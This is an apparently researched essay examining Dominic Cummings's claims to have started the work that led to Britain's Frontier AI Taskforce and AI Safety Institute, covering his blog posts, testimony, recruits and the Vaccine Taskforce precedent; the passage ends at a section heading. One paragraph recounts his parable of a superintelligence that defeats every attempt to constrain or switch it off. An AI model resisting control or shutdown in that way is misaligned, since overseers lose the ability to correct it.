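# Dominic Cummings's claims about the origins of UK frontier AI safety policy

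## What Cummings says he began, and what Britain set up in 2023

Dominic Cummings is a British political strategist who directed Vote Leave, the official campaign for leaving the European Union in the 2016 referendum. From July 2019 to November 2020 he was chief adviser to Prime Minister Boris Johnson and worked in Number 10, the prime minister's office in Downing Street. He wrote about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence before he took the job and has continued to do so since.

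In 2023 Britain set up a state body to study the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Cummings has said less than one might expect about whether his sixteen months in Number 10 helped bring this about.

### The bodies of 2023

Rishi Sunak's government began with the Foundation Model Taskforce. A foundation model is a large AI model, such as the ones behind chatbots, that developers adapt to many uses. In June 2023 ministers named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce and gave it an initial £100 million. The government said in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* that it was modelling the taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, the fast-moving unit that bought Covid vaccines in 2020. It promised Hogarth "the same agility and delegated authority".

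Ministers soon renamed the unit the Frontier AI Taskforce, a name it kept for only a few months. On 1 and 2 November 2023 Sunak hosted the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where he launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI). The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described it as the taskforce "on a permanent footing", with the job of testing the safety of new types of AI. The United States, Singapore and Google DeepMind, the London AI laboratory, agreed to work with the institute.

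AISI is not a regulator. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* said that the first step was to understand what advanced AI systems could do, and that this would then inform the rules. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) described researchers looking for dangers in AI models from outside the industry that makes them.

In February 2025 Keir Starmer's Labour government changed the institute's name to the AI Security Institute, keeping the initials AISI. In 2026 Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, appointed Lord Vallance to chair a new AI Taskforce, which he announced in the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. It is unrelated to Hogarth's taskforce, despite the name. In September the Cabinet Office gave Jade Leung a second post as security adviser to Vallance's taskforce (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI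 Security Institute*, 2026), which tied AISI to the prime minister's own operation. It is less clear how far the institute itself has moved into the prime minister's office. Its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to Burnham at the end of November (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026), and on the web page that carries the letter AISI still describes itself as part of the science department.

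Cummings left Number 10 two years and seven months before Hogarth's appointment. Johnson and then Liz Truss resigned as prime minister in that time. If Cummings's work led to AISI, its influence must have lasted through that period.

### His statements in order of date

Cummings was interested in the subject before he took his job. In a 2019 blog post, *On the referendum #31* (archived), he listed "AGI safety — the alignment problem" among his topics. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The alignment problem is the difficulty of getting such a system to pursue the goals its makers intend. He also asked how large a "Manhattan Project for AGI" would have to be.

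Cummings gave a much fuller account in March 2023, three months before Hogarth's appointment, in *Snippets 10*, a post on his Substack newsletter. His comments on Johnson and Covid were free to read, but the part on AI was for subscribers. Much of that part is a parable in which the Prussian king hands power to Otto von Bismarck, whom Cummings casts as a superintelligence. Every attempt to constrain or switch off Bismarck fails, and only age stops him. Cummings then wrote that he had turned up at Number 10 in July 2019 in an OpenAI T-shirt, hoping to make people think about where politics and technology meet. He said the data science team he started in January 2020 "was intended to help No10 deal with AI generally", but Johnson marginalised it and Truss moved it out of the prime minister's office on her first day.

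He said of Sunak's Number 10, "So far they've botched it." He thought the only partial solution was to do as the government had done with vaccines in 2020 and hire someone who reported to the prime minister and whom officials had to obey. He suggested a taskforce to buy about 100,000 GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, rather than the 3,000 the government had talked of, but he thought this was unlikely to happen. At the end he recommended following some accounts, including those of Hogarth and of Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind.

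A second account, which is harder to date, appears in *Q&A*, a long free page that Cummings last revised in April 2026. Describing his time in Number 10, he wrote of recruiting "outstanding people like Logan Graham (AI researcher) and James Phillips (neuroscientist)". The passage mentions Truss's attempt to remove the data team, so he wrote it, or at least revised it, after she took office in September 2022. It is therefore a recollection, and weaker evidence than a paper from 2020 would be. Elsewhere on the page he complained that Westminster had wasted a decade when it could have focused on AI, and that people treated the idea as "deeply eccentric even in January 2020".

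In *Dominic Cummings*, a free interview that the two men seem to have recorded around September 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked how much the intelligence agencies knew about AI. Cummings replied that "there just hasn't been a focus on AI", and told the T-shirt story again. He also described a meeting on biological risk in summer 2020. Officials told him that certain dangers were impossible or ten years off, but "James", a young scientist he had brought along, said he had already done nearly all of it in the laboratory. Hogarth had been in post for about three months when Cummings and Patel spoke. Cummings did not mention him in his answer on AI, or in a long passage on how he and others had designed the Vaccine Taskforce, where the comparison would have been easy to make.

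On 18 January 2024, eleven weeks after Bletchley, Cummings published a statement about two private conversations with Sunak, now on the free Q&A page. The first took place in 2022, just after Sunak became prime minister. Cummings had said he might return to Number 10 if he could ensure urgent action in five areas, one of them "AI and other technological capabilities". He wrote, "In all of these areas I started crucial work in 2019-20 ..."

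Cummings discussed the team again in a conversation at New College, Oxford, on 19 November 2024, which City Journal edited and published. He said that in 2020 he had "brought in various people from physics, data science, and AI" to work close to the prime minister, and that other countries had copied the idea. He also said Starmer had approved the team's destruction on his first day, though Rachel Sylvester later reported in the Observer that the Downing Street data science team was hiring new technical staff under Starmer. When asked whether existing states could cope with AI, Cummings said he was highly pessimistic and did not mention AISI, which was then a year old.

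The latest text is *AI and power* (Cummings 2026), which Cummings posted on 30 October 2026 for paying subscribers, with a free opening. The opening covers the mathematical problems AI had just solved, a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area and his own "highly incoherent" views. It does not mention the taskforce, AISI or his time in Number 10. A search of X, where he posts often, found no claim by him to have brought about the 2023 bodies. This is weak evidence that he made none, because posts there are hard to search and easy to delete.

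### Four claims that need different evidence

People who link Cummings to AISI tend to treat several claims as one, and a document that proves one claim may be no evidence for another.

The first claim is that Cummings's Number 10 took advanced AI seriously. He says outright that he did, and the 2019 post supports this. But he repeatedly describes colleagues who found the subject eccentric, which suggests that Number 10 as a whole did not. Hiring data scientists is also different from worrying about frontier AI. On the Q&A page, he lists sixteen areas of work that took up his time apart from Covid. None is about AI safety, though AI comes up in Graham's job description, in a passing reference to "AI and drones", and in a review of which regulations to scrap or amend. Agendas or advice to the prime minister from 2020 could show that the list is incomplete, but the T-shirt is weak evidence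 of that.

On his claim of real contact with DeepMind and other researchers, Cummings implies more than he states. He had visited OpenAI, and he recruited at least one AI researcher. He told Patel that when defence officials cited classified studies on the limits of drones, he answered, "Let's see what OpenAI and DeepMind make of these so-called studies." He didn't say whether either laboratory ever saw one. The account of the best-known contact comes from journalists. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) reported that Hassabis had attended a meeting of SAGE, the scientific group that advised the government on Covid, after Cummings brought him in. Attendance lists can settle whether he was there, but not whether anyone discussed the risks of AI.

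Cummings names Graham and Phillips among the people he recruited and praises the data team's later work, but he does not say that either man pressed the case for AI safety inside government. He comes closest in the March 2023 post, where he wrote that people had been briefing Whitehall on AI for months and that nobody had reinforced the few technical officials who cared. He gives no names there, though a reader who knows of Graham and Phillips may well assume he meant them. The recruits' own writing and the dates of their jobs are better evidence of whether they carried the concern forward after he left.

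Cummings does not make the last claim, that all this helped to cause the taskforce, the summit and AISI, in any of the statements above. He comes closest in *Snippets 10*, where he asked for a vaccine-style appointee and recommended following the man whom Sunak appointed three months later. The match is striking, but he was writing behind a paywall and forecasting what Number 10 would probably fail to do. The Vaccine Taskforce was also by then the obvious precedent for anyone in Whitehall who wanted to move fast.

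Two other possible links between Cummings and the 2023 policy look more promising than the data team, though he makes neither connection himself. The first is the Vaccine Taskforce, which ministers named as their model in 2023. Cummings told Patel that he, "with others", had argued in March 2020 for a separate entity outside the normal system. If that is right, he helped shape the model, whatever he did about AI. The second is his 2022 conversation with Sunak, who later hosted the Bletchley summit. Cummings included AI in a short list of urgent matters, but he says Sunak turned down his terms, and he does not suggest that the remark about AI had any effect.

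Critics came closest to asserting a causal link, and they meant it as an accusation. The campaign group The Citizens asked in *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) what part an investor's existing connections, "through ARIA and Dominic Cummings", had played in his selection for the taskforce. Cummings had pressed for the creation of ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research. Byline Times drew the same connection through Matt Clifford, ARIA's chair. Both were asking about patronage rather than the origins of the government's worry about frontier AI, which a tie between two men would not establish.

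Cummings's January 2024 statement suggests that he did not see AISI as his legacy. The government had by then created a taskforce, held a summit and founded an institute, yet he still placed AI among the areas where most of his work had come to nothing. "Most" leaves room for an exception such as AISI, but he named none.

### Regulation by the "old regimes"

In the opening of *AI and power*, Cummings predicts that AI will cause more destruction than optimists think. He writes that regulation by "the old regimes" will probably "do more harm than good" in most cases. He hopes AI "accelerates regime change" because he believes those regimes are driving the West towards violence and war. Going by the Q&A page, he uses "the old regimes" to mean the established parties and bureaucracies, along with bodies such as the EU and the UN.

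Cummings's doubts about regulation are compatible with his claim to have helped found a state safety body, because AISI tests models and has no power to license or ban them. In March 2023 he wanted the state to understand AI but doubted that it would write good rules. He wanted Number 10 to buy chips and appoint someone with real authority, and in the same post he predicted that ordinary safety regulation would stop people doing good things and might even encourage bad ones. He still had some sympathy then for those who thought regulation unavoidable.

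Ministers set up AISI so that its findings would feed into regulation, and *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) found it in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew louder. Anyone who takes credit for founding AISI takes on some responsibility for the rules that may follow from its work, yet Cummings expects such rules to do harm. He also seems to have lost interest in Westminster, where AISI is based. He wrote that he had moved his remaining attention away from "the farce of SW1", the Westminster postcode, and he offered ideas for what he would try in the White House or at a frontier company, but not in Number 10.

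Still, Cummings's silence about AISI does not rule out a connection between his work and the institute. Since leaving office, he has argued that the useful things he started mostly died once he had gone. A well-regarded institute that took shape under Sunak fits that argument badly, whether or not Cummings's recruits helped create it, so he has a reason not to mention it.

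## Number 10's dealings with AI researchers, 2019–2020

### The proposals of 2019

*On the referendum #31*, the blog post in which Cummings listed the alignment problem among his topics, is mostly about the Pentagon, drones and the management of very large projects, and discusses AGI near the end. Cummings called himself "extremely non-expert but interested" and reported that the experts disagreed widely about timing. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50% and had said that human extinction would "probably occur". Two physicists whom Cummings counted among the smartest people he had spoken to thought 50 to 80 years more likely than 20. Cummings took no side, arguing that even brilliant researchers forecast their own fields badly. In 1939, for example, Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that nobody could sustain a chain reaction in uranium, and three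 years later he oversaw one. Cummings concluded that people should put more resources into reducing the risks of AI.

He also worried that a dangerous breakthrough would leak almost at once, because he assumed that China and Russia had already hacked DeepMind and similar laboratories. That seemed to favour working in the open, where outsiders can find faults, as they do with internet security. But he asked "Are we snookered?!", because open systems improve by trial and error, and people who build something cleverer than themselves may have to get it right first time.

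Cummings's proposed solution was political and vague. He thought a "weird alliance" of technical people, political "renegades" and the public would have to surround the politicians and change how powerful people got things done. He also thought the world would need a new institution with global reach, because the UN was "worse than useless" for the purpose. He had a specific project in mind and promised to write about it separately. He did not suggest a British body to test AI models, which is what AISI became.

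Two asides in the post bear more directly on 2023. Cummings recommended an "excellent essay" by Ian Hogarth, *AI nationalism*, four years before ministers appointed Hogarth to run the taskforce. This suggests he already thought well of Hogarth, but it is not evidence that he had a hand in the appointment. Cummings also wrote that the few people who took AI safety seriously had "almost zero overlap with the policy/government world", a gap he was in a position to address within months.

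### The data team and Faculty

In January 2020 Cummings used his blog to invite "weirdos and misfits" to work in Number 10. On 26 May 2021 he told MPs that he had written that Number 10 lacked certain skills and needed to hire people, and that "by September we had built that team" (House of Commons, *Oral evidence*, 2021). But the Bureau of Investigative Journalism wrote in *How Dominic Cummings wasted the greatest opportunity of his life* (2020) that the advert's only tangible result was the hiring and rapid firing of two men with unacceptable views. Both accounts could be right if most of the team was recruited in other ways, as its best-documented member was.

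Ben Warner, a physicist and data scientist, had worked with Cummings on the Leave campaign. He became a special adviser, a political appointee who advises a minister, in December 2019, before the advert appeared. The Bureau reported that his job was to reorganise how Britain uses its statistics. He wanted to link the records that departments kept separately on education, income, benefits, migration, crime and health, as New Zealand had done.

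Some of Ben Warner's work was more basic. In *Statement of Evidence to Covid Inquiry*, Cummings (2023) recalled a January 2020 meeting about HS2, a planned high-speed railway. The transport department had supplied a graph showing exponential growth in demand. Warner pointed out that everybody in Britain would soon be riding on the line or building another, and wrote "this is a bullshit line" on the graph. From February he sat in for Number 10 on meetings of SAGE and the government's emergency committee, because Cummings could not follow the modelling himself.

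Ben Warner's brother Marc ran Faculty, an AI company he had co-founded in 2014. Marc had worked with Cummings before, but his dealings with the state predated Cummings's time in Number 10. Faculty first worked for the government in 2016, and Theresa May appointed Marc Warner to the AI Council, an advisory body, in 2019. Marc Warner (2023) told the Covid inquiry that Faculty won an open competition in January 2020 to become the AI lab partner of NHSX, the unit in charge of the health service's technology.

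Cummings told MPs, without naming Faculty, that in early March the company dropped its long-term work on the AI lab and put all its effort into a Covid dashboard of hospital data. But Marc Warner remembered that the original work continued and the Covid work was additional. He moved Faculty's most senior technical people onto the Covid work and worked on it almost full time himself until mid-July. He was close to decisions in Number 10 for only about two weeks, from 3 to 18 March.

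The project he describes most fully is the Early Warning System, which forecast how many Covid patients each hospital in England would admit and what kind of bed they would need. About a thousand NHS staff used it. Each forecast came with an explanation, and users could compare past forecasts with actual outcomes, so that they would trust the model neither too much nor too little. He called this having "safety built into its core". This is the closest he comes to AI safety, but it concerns the reliability of a hospital planning tool, not the risk of people losing control of an AGI.

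There is little evidence of a link between Faculty and DeepMind. In early March 2020 Cummings asked Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, to let both companies check the code behind the academic models of the epidemic. Vallance agreed, but in the chaos nothing happened until after the first wave had peaked. Later in March Cummings invited the heads of both companies to the same SAGE meeting. He evidently associated the two companies with each other, but neither episode shows a tie between Marc Warner and DeepMind's founders.

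A week after Cummings left, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism concluded that he had held far more power than most people ever do but had failed to build the data-driven state he wanted. Its reporters had spoken to 17 contractors, former government employees and members of his team. They noted that the national contact-tracing service had temporarily lost more than 10,000 cases because it used Excel spreadsheets, months after Number 10 received a warning about the spreadsheets. The post of chief digital officer was still empty more than a year after the government first advertised it. Several technologists had turned down work, some because of Brexit. Simon Stevens, the head of the NHS, had reportedly resisted feeding its performance data into Downing Street, which ended up with a simplified dashboard.

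Cummings did not respond to the Bureau's interview requests. He has answered the charge only indirectly, by arguing that he built things that worked and that officials closed many of them after he left. He told MPs that the NHS dashboard "completely transformed decision making" for about four months. He complained to the inquiry that the Vaccine Taskforce had become a normal Whitehall agency again in 2021, when it should have been working on the next generation of vaccines.

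The Bureau judged Cummings against a plan to remake the whole state, and by that standard its verdict is hard to dispute. Cummings was defending a dashboard and a small team, and he has some support on those. Senior NHS officials praised Faculty's forecasts, although in a case study that Faculty wrote. Neither side describes any work on the dangers of AI. The Bureau's reporters set out to explain his technological ambitions and found plans for statistics, dashboards and control centres.

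### Hassabis at SAGE

Hassabis's appearance at SAGE is the best-known contact between Cummings's Number 10 and a leading AI laboratory. It became public in May 2020, when the government published a list of participants in the group's meetings. Clarke (2020) noted in *Is Demis Hassabis' presence on SAGE a conflict of interest?*, for ITV, that he was the only one of 50 scientists without an academic, government or not-for-profit affiliation. Google owned DeepMind, so his attendance might have given one of the world's most powerful companies direct access to confidential information about the epidemic. The Government Office for Science replied that Hassabis had attended a single meeting, on 18 March, as a fellow of the Royal Society, to help with international comparisons. According to The London Economic, a DeepMind spokeswoman said that the chief scientific adviser had invited him.

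A year later, Cummings told MPs that he had begun sending SAGE papers to Tim Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician, and soon afterwards to Hassabis, because they could understand the technical detail and he could not. He said that they and Marc Warner had given him the confidence to tell Johnson to change course. His inquiry statement added that he had "asked Demis Hassabis and Marc Warner to attend" the meeting on 18 March. This supports the later Byline Times report that Cummings had brought Hassabis in, although the only evidence is Cummings's own word. It need not contradict DeepMind's account, because Vallance chaired SAGE and could have sent the invitation at Cummings's request.

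Cummings's account of the researchers' influence is harder to reconcile with the dates. On 14 March, he urged Johnson to abandon the official plan. He told MPs that he had first contacted Gowers in the week of 9 March, but told the inquiry that he did so on the 14th. If Hassabis became involved after Gowers, he may have confirmed a view that Cummings had already put to the prime minister.

The official record, *SAGE 17 minutes* (2020), lists Hassabis as a "data scientist" and does not mention DeepMind. It lists both Warner brothers but not Cummings, who says he was there in person; according to a note in the minutes, the record of observers may be incomplete. The scientists discussed school closures, testing, intensive care in London and how to publish their models' code. The minutes do not attribute remarks to anyone, but Cummings says that Hassabis called for a move towards lockdown as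 soon as possible and met some resistance.

During a national emergency, Cummings showed confidential papers to Hassabis, the head of an AI company, and wanted him at the meeting where scientists were settling their advice. This is good evidence that Hassabis had access and was trusted, but not that anyone discussed the risks of AI. Every item in the minutes concerns Covid, as does everything Cummings has reported Hassabis saying at the meeting. It would be odd if the two men had never discussed AI, but no record of such a conversation is public.

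### AI safety in the records of 2019–20

No known public document from 2019 or 2020 records AI safety as a subject of Number 10's work.

Cummings told the inquiry that he spent almost all his time outside Covid on science, technology and data, the civil service, national security, defence procurement and the causes of stagnant productivity. He gave MPs a similar list for the summer of 2020, adding planning rules. In *Why I went to No10 in summer 2019* (Cummings, 2021), he wrote that he had seen a "chance to improve science, defence, Whitehall and more". AI safety would fit under several of these headings, but he does not name it in any of these accounts.

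He also told MPs that in the summer of 2020 he had urged the cabinet secretary, who heads the civil service, to review every plan connected with the government's register of national risks. A concern about AGI would naturally belong in that register, but the dangers he mentioned to the committee were pandemics, solar flares, anthrax and bioterrorism.

Before he took office, Cummings had blogged about biological risk as well as AI. On 25 January 2020 he texted Matt Hancock, the health secretary, to ask how well the country had prepared for Ebola or a flu pandemic, and added, "I am going to dig into this plus bioterror". He has admitted that he did not follow this up properly, but the text is evidence that he took a concern from his blog into government. No comparable evidence has appeared for AI.

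The comparison is a bit unfair, since MPs and the inquiry were investigating a pandemic and Cummings searched for messages relevant to it. Other evidence may exist. In May 2023 the Cabinet Office gave him a laptop holding tens of thousands of his emails, and five months later he had not read them all. Much else was probably never written down, because he dealt with Johnson mostly by walking into his office and talking. The gap in the record is therefore weak evidence about whether Cummings raised AI safety in conversation. It is stronger evidence against an organised programme, which would have needed staff, money or a formal request to a department, and would probably have left traces outside his own inbox.

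### ARIA and the Vaccine Taskforce

Two institutions that Cummings pressed for outlasted his time at Number 10. He had already argued for one of them, ARIA, in the 2019 post, where he complained that hardly anyone funded research the way ARPA, an American defence agency, had when it helped to create the internet. He wrote that Whitehall had resisted the lesson for decades. He admired the freedom ARPA gave researchers, and he quoted the computer scientist Alan Kay on administrators who would rather control a mediocre process than lose control of a brilliant one. He later told the inquiry that ARIA was one of his projects outside Covid. Parliament passed the law creating it in 2022, after he had left. The 2019 post also discusses AGI, but Cummings wanted a British ARPA for science in general, not as an answer to the alignment problem.

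Official accounts credit Vallance with the idea for the Vaccine Taskforce, while Cummings says that he and others called for it in March 2020. The messages and dates in Cummings's inquiry statement indicate that both contributed. From late February, several people, including Marc Warner, were telling Cummings to reject the assumption that a vaccine would come too late to matter and to set up "a Manhattan Project for vaccines". The plan he put to Johnson on 14 March included a huge effort on vaccines. Ten days later, Vallance texted Cummings that he wanted to set up a taskforce and that it could not all sit in the health department. He asked whether Cummings was supportive, and Cummings replied that he definitely was.

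On this evidence, Cummings and his circle were arguing for a crash programme before Vallance sent his text, and Vallance proposed the unit that ran it. Cummings then helped to shape it, writing to Vallance and others on 16 April to ask for very fast funding decisions, a named leader, and factories to be built while the scientists were still working. In May he pressed for a much bigger budget and for Kate Bingham, whom Johnson had chosen to lead the taskforce, to be able to spend it without Hancock's approval. According to Cummings, Johnson had approved the idea in April with "remarkably little discussion". Cummings thought that nearly dying of Covid had made the prime minister take it seriously.

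Marc Warner confirms part of this. He remembers informal talk of "Manhattan-style" vaccine projects in mid-March, and in April he worked with outside experts on a proposal called the BlueDot Project, which he shared with Cummings. The government did not adopt it in that form, and he does not know whether it influenced anybody. Warner, the head of an AI company, was among those pressing for a crash vaccine programme three years before ministers modelled an AI taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce. This connection through vaccine policy is the closest documented link between Cummings's AI contacts and the events of 2023.

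Cummings told MPs in May 2021 that if he had been prime minister, he would have put Marc Warner in charge of the entire Covid response, with "as close to kingly authority as the state has legally" and the right to fire anyone. In March 2023 he recommended a similar appointment for AI.

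## From Cummings's departure to the AI Safety Institute, 2020–2023

### James Phillips in Number 10

Some of the people Cummings had recruited stayed in Number 10 after he left in November 2020. Of these, James Phillips, a neuroscientist not long out of his PhD, is the most likely to have carried concern about AI into the following years. He already knew Cummings slightly through a circle of people who studied how ARPA and other famous laboratories had worked, and he joined after the January 2020 blog post. He started on 15 April 2020, about seven months before Cummings left, and, according to Research Professional News, remained a special adviser until September 2022, about 22 months after Cummings's departure.

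Phillips has given the most direct testimony that the recruits took AI risk seriously. Days before the Bletchley summit, he wrote in The Spectator that his team "would often speak with frontline artificial intelligence researchers" and grew more and more concerned. According to him, researchers at technology companies believed they were much closer to superintelligence than anyone admitted publicly, and some were frightened because they did not know how to control systems that behaved unpredictably. He gave these dangers as the reason for the summit.

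He did not say when the talks took place. He placed them in his "time in No. 10", which covers all 29 months. He also called himself one of Cummings's "weirdos and misfits", but that describes how he got the job. His other recollections suggest that the talks were less likely to have taken place in 2020 than later. In Statecraft's *How to Build the British ARPA*, an interview about his time in government, he said that the pandemic took up much of his first year at least. Before he started, Ben Warner asked him to look for things the government was missing about Covid, and he spent about ten days in his parents' garden telephoning scientists. He then fought for months over testing and attended meetings about ARIA twice a week. OpenAI released GPT-3, a much more capable language model than its predecessors, in the middle of 2020, so he may have had some alarming conversations that autumn. But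 a concern that grew over many conversations probably took longer than seven busy months to develop.

Phillips does not describe AI safety as part of his job in the Statecraft interview. He worked closely with Cummings and reported to Munira Mirza, who ran the prime minister's Policy Unit. He mentions DeepMind as a model for new research institutes and Hassabis as someone who might one day judge ARIA's results. The interview was mostly about ARIA and Covid, so he may have left AI out. He had no fixed brief, so he could have pursued the subject without anyone assigning it to him.

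One possible trace of such work is a sentence in the National AI Strategy, published in September 2021, ten months after Cummings left. In it, the government said it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. Phillips was then the science and technology adviser in Number 10 and could have contributed to it, though he does not claim this in the article or the interview.

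### The Blair–Hague report

Phillips left government a month before Sunak became prime minister and two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so any influence he had on the decisions of 2023 came from outside government. His main contribution was *A New National Purpose* (Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues, 2023), a report on AI for Tony Blair, the former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader. It called for a much larger and faster government effort, including a national laboratory for AI safety.

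The report came out on 13 June 2023, after ministers had launched the taskforce in April, as stated in the report, and Sunak had announced the summit on 7 June. Hogarth's appointment followed on 18 June. Ministers may have seen drafts, but judging by the public dates alone, the report could only have affected how the taskforce developed, not the decision to create it.

Its recommendations had mixed success. Macon-Cooney and colleagues wanted the head of the taskforce to report directly to the prime minister, and Hogarth reported jointly to Sunak and the technology secretary. They wanted the government to dissolve the AI Council, the advisory body on which Marc Warner had sat. In September Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor and former member, told the Lords about his time there "when it existed" (Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023)). They thought the taskforce's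 £100 million, less than a tenth of DeepMind's annual budget, was too little, but the figure was unchanged in November. They also asked for a law to give the taskforce the freedoms of the Vaccine Taskforce, but did not get one.

Phillips's best claim to have influenced AISI rests on Sentinel, the laboratory they proposed. It would have researched and tested safe AI and become the "brain" of a British and an international regulator. Five months later Sunak launched an institute that tests AI models. The two are similar, but Hogarth told the Lords that his instructions in June were to build a research team quickly and help the government find the right guardrails. A team like that could have become AISI without anyone borrowing from Sentinel. Sunak also left out the link to a regulator, and he did not follow the advice to wind down the AI work of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute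 for data science.

The report's lessons from 2020 are about how to run things in Whitehall. Phillips had spent that spring arguing that testing everybody with a fast, less sensitive Covid test could do more good than testing a few people with a very accurate one. Cummings asked him to write up the case, which he did in 20 pages on a Sunday afternoon, and senior scientists accepted it in July. But the government gave the work to the organisation that ran the existing tests, whose staff had resisted the idea. Phillips concluded that a new policy needs a new team. Three years later he and his co-authors wrote that the AI taskforce should "build its own team, not simply inherit existing units". They also wanted to exempt it from Treasury business cases, which require people to know in advance what their research will discover. Phillips had helped to give ARIA much the same freedom.

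Another passage casts doubt on the claim that the 2020 team had alerted the state to AI. Macon-Cooney and colleagues complained that the government's advisory channels had missed the rise of large language models until ChatGPT was headline news, and that even recent official strategies contained little or nothing about AGI. Phillips had advised the prime minister on science for much of that time. If he passed on the researchers' fears, they had not, according to his own report, changed the advice that ministers were getting.

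### Matt Clifford and Henry de Zoete

Matt Clifford did more than Phillips to build the institutions of 2023, but his tie to Cummings is much weaker. He co-founded Entrepreneur First, which helps people start technology companies. TIME reported that he helped design the taskforce in the spring of 2023. Sunak then appointed him one of his two representatives for the summit, where Clifford led the negotiations.

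ARIA connects Cummings to Clifford. Phillips recalls that a British ARPA was one of four demands Cummings made before joining Johnson in 2019. But Clifford became ARIA's first chair in 2022, according to ITPro's *Who is Matt Clifford?*, and Cummings had left office more than a year earlier. Phillips remembers Vallance sitting on the interview panels for ARIA's leaders but does not mention Cummings having any part in the choice.

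Clifford also had better sources on AI than anyone in Whitehall. Hassabis had backed Entrepreneur First, and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, had invested in it in 2017. According to Clarke (2025), in *Matt Clifford*, Hoffman asked Clifford at the end of a board meeting in the summer of 2022, "Do you wanna see something cool?" Hoffman was then on the board of OpenAI, which finished GPT-4 that summer.

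In November 2023, Clifford gave a House of Commons committee his reasons for the summit. GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train. He expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much, and their makers could not say beforehand what the models would be able to do. None of these reasons depends on work done in 2020. Clifford already held a public appointment at ARIA, which probably made it easier for Sunak to bring him in, but his contacts with the laboratories would have made him an obvious candidate anyway.

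Henry de Zoete knew Cummings far better. He was a special adviser to Michael Gove, then education secretary, from 2010 to 2013, and later became digital director of Vote Leave. He worked closely with Cummings in both jobs, according to *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026). In 2020 he joined the Cabinet Office board as a non-executive director. Gove was then the minister in charge of the department, so Gove is at least as likely as Cummings to have wanted de Zoete there.

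De Zoete, a former colleague of Cummings, became Sunak's adviser on AI in 2023. His official biography credits him with leading the work on both AISI and the summit (UK government's *Henry De Zoete*), and he is now a director of AISI. But he worked for Sunak, who had his own reasons to want such an adviser. His biographies do not mention any work on AI policy before 2023. They describe a company that switched people's energy suppliers to save them money, and investments in more than a hundred start-ups. He may well have discussed AI with Cummings over the years, but there is no public record of it.

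### What the taskforce copied from the Vaccine Taskforce

Ministers copied the Vaccine Taskforce's style of leadership for the AI taskforce. Johnson had asked Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist, to find vaccines. Like Hogarth, she came from outside the civil service with the prime minister's backing and orders to move fast. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described itself in its first progress report as "a start-up inside government". When Hogarth arrived in June, the technology department had one frontier AI researcher. Eleven weeks later he had a team with more than 50 years of combined experience, and an advisory board that included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and the director of GCHQ, the electronic intelligence agency.

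The AI taskforce did not receive the Vaccine Taskforce's exemptions from normal government rules, which Cummings considered essential. He told Patel that Johnson had instructed the Vaccine Taskforce to ignore British and EU procurement rules and had freed it from Whitehall's usual hiring procedures. The AI taskforce "plays by the same rules as the rest of government", according to its progress report. Normal Treasury controls applied to its spending, and the department's most senior official was responsible for its accounts.

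The two units also did different kinds of work. Macon-Cooney and colleagues pointed out that the Vaccine Taskforce had a single clear task, buying vaccines, and dealt mostly with companies and laboratories. The AI taskforce had to work out which problems to tackle and needed the cooperation of many departments.

The progress report also says that Hogarth's researchers worked closely with No10 Data Science, the team Cummings had started in 2020, to get the computing infrastructure they needed for work such as fine-tuning (training an existing model further) and interpretability (studying what happens inside a model). This is the clearest documented link between the data team and AI safety work, but it dates from after the decision to set up the taskforce, and it concerned equipment.

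People from outside Cummings's recruitment drive had also gained experience during Covid. Ollie Ilott, the taskforce's director, had run the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team in the first year of the pandemic and then worked in Sunak's private office. Hogarth praised his "General Groves" energy, a reference to the general who ran the Manhattan Project. Cummings also cites Groves as an example, as he did to Patel, but so do many people who are impatient with bureaucracy.

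### Cummings's talks with Sunak

When Patel said that Cummings had helped to make Sunak chancellor in 2020, Cummings replied that he had done so because the existing chancellor was not up to the job and Sunak was bright, hard-working and willing to cooperate with Number 10. He did not mention AI. Sunak became prime minister more than two years after his appointment as chancellor.

Cummings and Sunak met privately in London in December 2022 and again over dinner in North Yorkshire in July 2023, according to LBC's *Dominic Cummings was not offered a job in secret meeting*. The Sunday Times broke the story at the end of 2023, and Cummings published his longer statement in January 2024. He said Sunak had wanted his help to win the next election. In return, Cummings had asked for action on nuclear weapons infrastructure, pandemics, defence procurement, AI and "broken core government institutions",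 according to ITV News' *Rishi Sunak 'wanted secret deal with me to win next election'* (2023). The Independent quoted him describing these as things "we started fixing in 2020 but Boris abandoned".

By Cummings's account, AI came up, but it is not clear that AI safety did. The newspapers reported AI as one item in his list. The January statement grouped it with "other technological capabilities", which suggests he saw it more as something for the state to build than as a danger to control. Sunak's spokesman confirmed only a "private political discussion" and said there had been no job offer (Banbury FM's *No job offer made to Dominic Cummings in meetings with PM* (2024)).

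The July dinner was too late to explain the 2023 policy, because Sunak had already launched the taskforce, announced the summit and appointed Hogarth. The December meeting is a more plausible explanation, because it took place about four months before the taskforce launched. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Sunak would soon hear about AI from many other people.

### ChatGPT, the warnings and the officials

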